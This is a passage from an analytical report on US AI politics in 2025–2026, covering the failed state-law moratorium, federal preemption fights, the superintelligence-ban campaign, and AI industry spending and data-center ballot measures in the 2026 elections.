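Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a letter against the provision from more than 140 organizations. According to Demand Progress, the signers included the SEIU, Greenpeace and the American Federation of Teachers, as well as Mozilla and the Alphabet Workers Union. They expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". They tried to appeal to Republicans by mentioning AI bills in Kentucky, Ohio and North Dakota (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). The head of EPIC (2025), a privacy group that also signed, asked Congress to preserve "states' rights", a phrase more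 common among conservatives.

If Crosson is right that interest groups have sorted into two party teams, Republicans would have learned very little from a list of unions, environmentalists and consumer groups. A letter from 40 state attorneys general of both parties was probably more informative. It appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), a collection of papers from a hearing that May. The Republican half of the collection is mostly letters from startups, technology associations and chambers of commerce, but two landlords' associations also wrote. States had been trying to regulate the algorithms that landlords use to set rents, so some landlords had their own reason to want a national rule.

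### The opponents' reasons

Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Several of the ten overlap, but together with the groups' letters they show six main concerns:

| Concern | An opponent who raised it | What that opponent wanted to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group | State laws against AI-generated pornography, including images of children |
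| Artists | Music Artists Coalition | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses |
| Civil rights | National Fair Housing Alliance | Remedies for people whom AI systems harm |
| Workers | Teamsters | States' power to protect workers from the effects of AI |
| States' rights | National Conference of State Legislatures | State legislatures' authority |
| Safety | Encode | States' ability to respond to new risks |

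Data & Society, a research institute, warned that states could no longer prevent algorithms from causing unsafe or discriminatory results in government programs, a concern closer to the earlier disputes over benefits.

These opponents wanted different things from Congress. The National Conference of State Legislatures was defending its members' authority, so a strict federal law that overrode the states would have troubled it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to a moratorium with no federal plan behind it, which he feared would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. While Congress was offering only a moratorium without federal rules, they could all oppose it without agreeing on which arrangement would be best.

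The moratorium's opponents also had an easier choice than California's bail reformers, who could stop the algorithm only by keeping cash bail. If the moratorium failed, Tennessee could keep protecting musicians and California could keep regulating frontier AI. Groups with incompatible plans could pursue them in different states, so they gave up very little by defeating the moratorium.

### How the Senate vote reached 99 to 1

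Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids a filibuster but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that states would have to choose between protecting their residents and connecting them to the internet.

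Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about the moratorium's effect on the ELVIS Act and laws on children's safety online. At the end of June she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' likenesses, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The money at stake was a new $500 million fund.

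On June 30, more than 130 organizations objected in a joint letter that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. A state that required chatbot companies to check users' ages, for example, would be imposing a duty that other businesses don't have, and a company could ask a court to decide whether the burden was excessive. The exemption might therefore have protected few of the laws it named. The remaining opposition would have come largely from the left if the exemptions had satisfied the children's and artists' groups, but the letter's signers included the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative group, as well as Greenpeace and the NAACP. The opponents of California's bail law, also an unlikely coalition, never had a joint letter.

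Blackburn abandoned the compromise that day and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her proposal, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition to the provision. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they needed four Republicans. Once it was clear that at least four would join them, the provision's supporters had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted for removal. Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that campaigns against what it considers panic about AI, had urged the Senate to keep the House language, arguing that it would leave technology-neutral laws in force. Neither the group nor the White House changed its position after the vote.

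Since the decisive votes were Republican, conservative opponents may have had influence out of proportion to their numbers. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn describes a group of conservatives who used the messaging app Signal to coordinate against the moratorium, and credits them with "a non-trivial role". But he took part himself, and the group's influence is hard to separate from that of Republican governors, attorneys general and Blackburn's constituents in the music business.

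### From a defense bill to an executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes another joint letter, from more than 250 organizations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Whistleblower groups argued separately, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that preemption would threaten employees who expose problems inside AI companies and the state protections those employees had helped bring about. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

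President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed other agencies to identify "onerous" state laws and called for withholding some broadband money and other grants from states that kept them. Matsui (2025), a Democratic representative from California, had described these measures in a letter opposing the draft order.

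An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court and put conditions on federal money where Congress has allowed that. Opponents could therefore no longer win by persuading four Republican senators, as they had in July. They now needed lawyers and favorable judges, or a state willing to risk its grants. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

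### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Because a moratorium with no concessions had failed, supporters of preemption began to offer something in return. In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for one national approach with some protections for children. Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, reported that many child-safety advocates thought the framework did not go far enough.

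In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53, so the federal draft was stricter on audits than the state law it would have suspended.

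House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan had helped write it, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft's audits were the kind of rule that safety groups had sought in California, but they gave unions and consumer advocates little reason to accept a three-year preemption of state laws.

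A different deal might divide the opponents more effectively. The conservatives in Littlejohn's group had adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passed strong protections of its own. Anthropic took a similar position, giving $20 million to a group that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Both could in principle accept preemption, but the conservatives mainly want protection for families and Anthropic wants transparency about frontier AI. Groups that object to any federal override could not accept either deal.

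### What the Alliance for a Better Future wants

Littlejohn's Signal group grew into the Alliance for a Better Future. Two later accounts describe the alliance in almost opposite terms. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* covered its launch in March 2026 and presented it as a coalition for stronger laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated after the November elections, calls it "a pro-AI group backing Republicans" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, a political fund that wants one federal law to preempt state laws.

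The alliance's origins and its own publications support Axios's account. Its founders came together to fight preemption. Its policy council, which Littlejohn chairs, has members from the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Institute for Family Studies and the Heritage Foundation. In *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), Alliance for Better Future's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections. The group also published a poll showing wide support for making AI companies liable for harm, and planned to spend at least $10 million that year.

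Gage's description may reflect the group's spending on Republican Senate candidates, or its habit of calling itself "pro-innovation". The name Alliance for a Better Future is also easy to confuse with Alliance for the Future, a separate group that had lobbied for the moratorium. The Alliance for a Better Future is best described as a conservative group that wants binding safeguards and opposes preemption without them. It can hold that position and still prefer Republicans in an election, but its money may then help elect senators who side with the president on AI, and its progressive allies on preemption would be unlikely to forgive that.

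### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that varying state laws hurt small companies most. In the House record, a group of startup founders counted more than 600 state AI bills in 2025. Engine, which lobbies for startups, estimated that a startup spends $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or changes a privacy law, while a new company has about $50,000 a month to run on. If AI laws cost as much and five states changed theirs in a year, the company would spend $75,000 to $300,000, or six weeks to six months of its budget.

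This argument is stronger against some state laws than others. Colorado's original law covered ordinary businesses that used AI, so a small firm could face real costs. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, so a startup would gain little from the law's suspension, although it might still fear what states will do next.

Supporters also deny that preemption means no regulation. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, and its partners asked Congress for a temporary freeze while it worked out a national approach. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* adds that existing laws would still apply in the meantime. The 140 groups had already countered in 2025 that a regulator enforcing a general anti-discrimination law may need information about how an algorithm works,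 and that the rules Congress wanted to suspend included the state rules that would provide it.

Freezing state laws before passing a federal one would also change the bargaining. Companies that face many state laws have a strong reason to support a federal one, even if it has some demanding rules. After a freeze they would have much less reason, and Congress might let the freeze run for years without replacing the laws. The founders who asked for a moratorium offered little assurance against this, writing that "we hope Congress will quickly convene all stakeholders". But groups that are content with their states' laws also have little reason to compromise on a national standard.

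Congress had passed neither a freeze nor a standard by December 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), in Lawfare, predicts that differing state laws will survive Congress's change of control but says a federal standard has become possible. A standard would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in the next Congress to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees divided government as a chance for light regulation that both branches could accept.

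### The call for a superintelligence ban

A campaign to prevent superintelligence needs a new rule and someone to enforce it, because companies are free to keep developing the technology under current law.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

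The short statement could attract such different people partly because it left so much open. It did not specify which government would decide that a system was too capable, how anyone would measure a scientific consensus, or what to do about countries that refused to take part. Supporters of a superintelligence ban agree on the general goal but start to disagree over the particulars, unlike Sunstein's judges, who could agree on a particular case despite their different philosophies.

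The institute followed with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Its endorsers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. A separate organization, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is much closer to a joint campaign than to a list of names. It brings together more than 50 groups and employs a chief executive whose duties include coordinating their policy work. But many progressive groups, such as Color of Change and Data & Society, had also signed their own program, and the AI Now Institute lists its signers.

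### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke back to back at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Public alarm about AI was unusually high. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone within the decade, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported a slowdown, according to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026).

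Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of AI billionaires and warned of catastrophe, and Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". But they disagreed about what to do, Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon thought legislation would be too complicated and slow and preferred that Trump take executive action. Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction as a "hoax" and rejected new federal guardrails the day before, so executive action looked no quicker than legislation.

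They also disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). He wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party, which is hard to combine with the cooperation that a joint pause would need. A government could conceivably restrict only chips while negotiating, and might even use the restrictions as leverage.

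The disagreement over China affects whether a domestic ban could pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress might need to impose guardrails, but he rejected a moratorium on development, saying, "We will lose the race." Sanders's treaty is meant to answer that objection, and Bannon's plan to hold China back answers it differently. Congress would have to choose one of them in a bill or leave the matter to the president.

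### Writing the ban into a bill

Later that month, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

A ban that takes effect only once superintelligence exists might come too late, so the bill has to identify warning signs in weaker systems. A narrow list of signs might miss a dangerous system, while a broad one might ban products that people already use. In *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would ban existing products. People could sign the 2025 statement without taking a view on how broad the list should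 be.

The new department is also likely to cause disagreement. It would appeal to progressives who want a strong regulator, but many conservatives who fear concentrated power also distrust federal agencies. The Alliance for a Better Future supports federalism and wants decisions made locally where possible.

In November, Casar said a narrower ban would be a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Supporters would have to agree on less, and existing products would be more likely to stay legal. The ban would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, because AI companies already use their models for much of their research and programming.

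### Whom the safety alarm helps

Sanders and Bannon both distrust the AI companies, and some writers on the left think that distrust should extend to the companies' warnings. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), Wimbish and Dayen argued that panic leads to bad policy and that a slowdown might suit OpenAI and Anthropic financially, since both were spending heavily. Amodei had suggested letting the largest companies coordinate as they slowed down. Wimbish and Dayen called the companies' plans for a self-regulatory body "cartelization" and preferred that the government use existing laws.

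The financial argument is suggestive, but it can't show why the companies raised the alarm. A company might welcome a truce with its rivals because it was losing money or because its managers really feared a catastrophe. Coxon had given up a well-paid job, which is hard to explain as a way of protecting Anthropic's finances.

The worry about coordination is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the biggest companies agree among themselves to hold back, they may reduce competition and shut out smaller rivals. A public rule with an outside enforcer would avoid some of this risk, though a costly rule could favor companies that can afford to comply. Sanders welcomed the companies' pledges to slow down but said they were "not enough".

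Under existing laws, prosecutors can charge people with hacking or fraud, and families can sue over a chatbot's advice. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they don't clearly forbid a company from building a system it might lose control of. Supporters of a superintelligence ban therefore consider existing law inadequate, though someone who thinks that risk is small can reasonably be satisfied with it.

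### The White House accord

Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The name is confusing because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The accord did not ban what Sanders and the Future of Life Institute call superintelligence.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The six did not include Amazon or Microsoft, which also develop AI models.

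Bannon had asked for executive action, and this was a mild form of it. Only the companies had to consent, so Trump did not need to win over Congress, the unions or the safety groups, or settle the disagreement about China. The companies gave up little, since they can withdraw from a voluntary commitment. Sanders was not satisfied, and in early December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called again for a pause and a ban.

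The accord also leaves the dispute over preemption unresolved. Agreeing to an audit under a voluntary accord doesn't exempt a company from SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

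## What the 2026 elections showed about AI coalitions

Congress will decide whether a federal law replaces the states' AI laws, so people on both sides of that dispute spent money on the elections of November 3, 2026. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. The AI industry did badly in both the candidate races and the local measures, but the reasons are much less clear than the results.

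### Who paid for the campaigns

Gage's guide comes from a political organization, the Higher Ground Institute, but takes its spending figures from a tracker of federal filings. By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million. Groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that favor lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

| Network | Main donors | What it wants |
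|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides the states |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million, to a nonprofit arm); Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier AI, with support from both parties |
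| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Stronger rules, and voters who punish politicians for taking AI money |

Anthropic's share of the election spending is hard to determine. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Other donors, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, funded the super PACs. Still, a nonprofit that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

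Some groups that favor "stricter rules" also distrust each other's methods. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", while Public First is funded largely by people who build AI. Guardrails also has donors who work in the industry.

Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by November 3. Of that, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. White's total is higher than Gage's later figure, probably because the two trackers include different committees. Neither count covers everything the industry spent on politics. AI companies and their leading figures had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

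AI money was still a small part of the campaign. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) puts outside spending on congressional races at $3.2 billion in the general election and $777 million in the primaries, so the AI groups contributed about 2 percent of the total. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on December 3, shows that the pro-Trump super PAC alone paid out $471.2 million during the year.

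### An expensive primary in Manhattan

The largest AI fight came in June, when Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the two sides' total at $27 million.

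Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told supporters that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies behind the spending. Leading the Future's advertising may have helped defeat Bores, but Lasher also advocated regulation.

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", in remarks posted by Encode AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored California's frontier AI bills, said politicians no longer seemed to fear Leading the Future. Their argument is sensible, though both men had reasons to play down the loss. Leading the Future had copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of attacking a few critics to deter other politicians. A legislator who watched the Bores race might fear an $8 million attack but could also expect $15 million in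 help.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November with Public First's support. Another legislator who wrote a frontier AI law lost, and two races are too few to show whether writing such a law helps or harms a career.

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is planning for 2028, so it may have been saving money as well as avoiding hostile voters.

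### Public First's record in a Democratic wave

Democrats won both chambers. They flipped at least seven Senate seats, the Associated Press reported, as cited by Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. By Gage's later count they also flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First had supported candidates of both parties through separate super PACs, and these are the general-election candidates whom Gage names:

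| Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
| Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

Someone who guessed that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right eight times out of nine. PaidForPolitics found that two of the main Democratic super PACs had put 100 and 91 percent of their general-election money behind winners, while two of the main Republican ones had put 3 and 4 percent behind winners. Public First could therefore have got these results even if its advertising had no effect.

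The two groups that attack AI money had ten targets, and all ten lost. Gage counts 11 targets and 11 defeats, but that includes Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effects of the Democratic wave and the money are hard to separate. The wave doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, but that is only one race.

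Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, naming three Republicans it supported: Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It spent by far the most on Graham, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. But Gage also credits the network, which wants light regulation, with the victory of Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, outside its list of safe seats. Singer, a Republican supported by the network that wants binding rules, ran in the same district and lost.

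These records also measure primary spending by the November results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout's primary and Public First spent $960,000 on Marques's. Both candidates won their nominations, so the spending may have achieved its purpose before they lost in the November wave.

Crypto is a useful comparison because voters are unlikely to have opposed its candidates out of anger about data centers. The industry spent about $170 million, mostly to help Republicans, and also lost heavily. Its main network, Fairshake, still advertised a 92 percent success rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

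A better test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar districts. If Democrats in such districts typically gained 8 points over the previous election, and one supported by Public First gained 9, a reasonable first estimate of the money's effect would be 1 point. That estimate could still be wrong, because super PACs may pick candidates who were going to do well anyway.

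The Republican losses matter to Public First, whatever caused them, because its plan depends on both parties adopting the issue. Electing Democrats in a year that favored them does little to achieve that.

### Campaign ads about something else

Voters often could not have learned from the AI groups' ads that the election had anything to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". A vote for either man is very weak evidence of what the voter thought of AI regulation.

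One ad that did mention AI came from the Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that had launched as a campaign for binding safeguards. The ad, which ran in Kansas, promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology "for their benefit". The ad fits Gage's description of a pro-AI group better than the alliance's own publications do. The Republican Senate candidates the group supported in Maine, Michigan and Iowa all lost, as did the senator it supported in Kansas.

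Democrats were more willing to bring up technology. They ran ads against data centers or the technology industry in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. That is plausible, especially in South Carolina, but Democrats gained almost everywhere, and other big donors' candidates lost too. To test the claim, one would need to check whether Democrats gained more where a data center was a local issue than in similar places where it was not.

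### Forty-one local votes on data centers

The local measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only about data centers. Voters went against the industry on 40 of the 41 measures, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota.

The measures varied in strictness. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into the city's charter, while voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating limits on large data center companies that seek tax breaks. Other places adopted moratoriums. Someone who would welcome a data center that paid its full share of taxes could vote Yes in Perry but might have hesitated in Edgewater.

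Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A voter who worries about the electricity bill and one who worries about the river can support the same moratorium, much as Sunstein described.

Barbara Trish, in an article carried by Fortune, put the average margin at 49 points, or roughly 74.5 percent to 25.5. A margin that large is hard to reach with one party's votes. In a hypothetical town split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, Democrats could supply at most 50 of those 74.5 points, so at least 49 percent of Republicans would also have to vote for the restriction. If the town were 60 percent Republican, that minimum would rise to 57.5 percent.

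Voters on the left and right therefore almost certainly took the same side in many of these places. Unlike the reformers who opposed Proposition 25, they could also accept the result, since stopping a data center leaves a town as it was. They were strange bedfellows in their party loyalties, but they wanted the same thing on this question.

Forty wins out of 41 still overstates how the whole country would vote. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and measures usually reach the ballot where people are already upset about a project. A town's vote also decides only what happens in that town. Someone can vote against a data center next door, use a chatbot every day, and have no opinion on whether Congress should override California's SB 53.

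### What 56 percent of voters said

Gage cites an NBC exit poll, reported by Politico, in which 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The wording is not enough to show that voters gave a mandate.

"AI and data centers" puts two subjects into one answer. A voter worried about electricity prices, one worried about losing control of superintelligence, and one who wants more data centers for the construction jobs all count. "Crucial or major" also combines two levels of importance. And people can have several major reasons for a vote, so 56 percent doesn't mean that AI outranked the cost of living or opinions of Trump.

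The poll also doesn't show how many votes AI changed. Suppose 560 of 1,000 voters give this answer, but 500 of them would have voted the same way regardless. If AI moved 40 of the other 60 from the Republican to the Democrat and 20 the other way, the Democrat's margin would improve by 4 points, which could decide a close race. If all 560 would have voted the same way anyway, AI would have changed no votes, but the poll result would still be 56 percent.

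The figure does suggest that AI had become a familiar election issue. Most voters were at least willing to say that it mattered to them, which they might not have done a few years earlier.

### Whether left and right want the same rules

Other polls from 2026 also found broad unease. In a September CNN poll, more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Gallup found that 70 percent opposed AI data centers in their local area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life, the Campaign Legal Center reports.

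Such large majorities must include many people from both parties, but the figures measure worry and opposition to construction, not which laws people would prefer. People who strongly disagree about Sanders's superintelligence bill could give CNN and Gallup the same answers.

A more useful survey would have people rank specific options, such as state laws, a federal standard with audits, and a ban on the most advanced systems, and report the rankings by party. Respondents would also need to say which option they would accept as second best, because second choices mattered so much in the example of the three bail options.

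Republican and Democratic politicians are further apart on data centers than their voters seem to be. In September, Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on several AI issues. Rouhandeh writes that most results were mixed within both parties, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Rouhandeh attributes the gap to the Trump administration's decision to stake its economic program on AI, which ties congressional Republicans to the industry.

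Before the election, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* suggested that local opposition to data centers might grow into a national movement and divide Trump's supporters. The local votes are consistent with many of his supporters disagreeing with him about data centers. But in November, those who wanted to punish a pro-industry Republican usually had to send a Democrat to Congress rather than a Republican skeptical of the industry.
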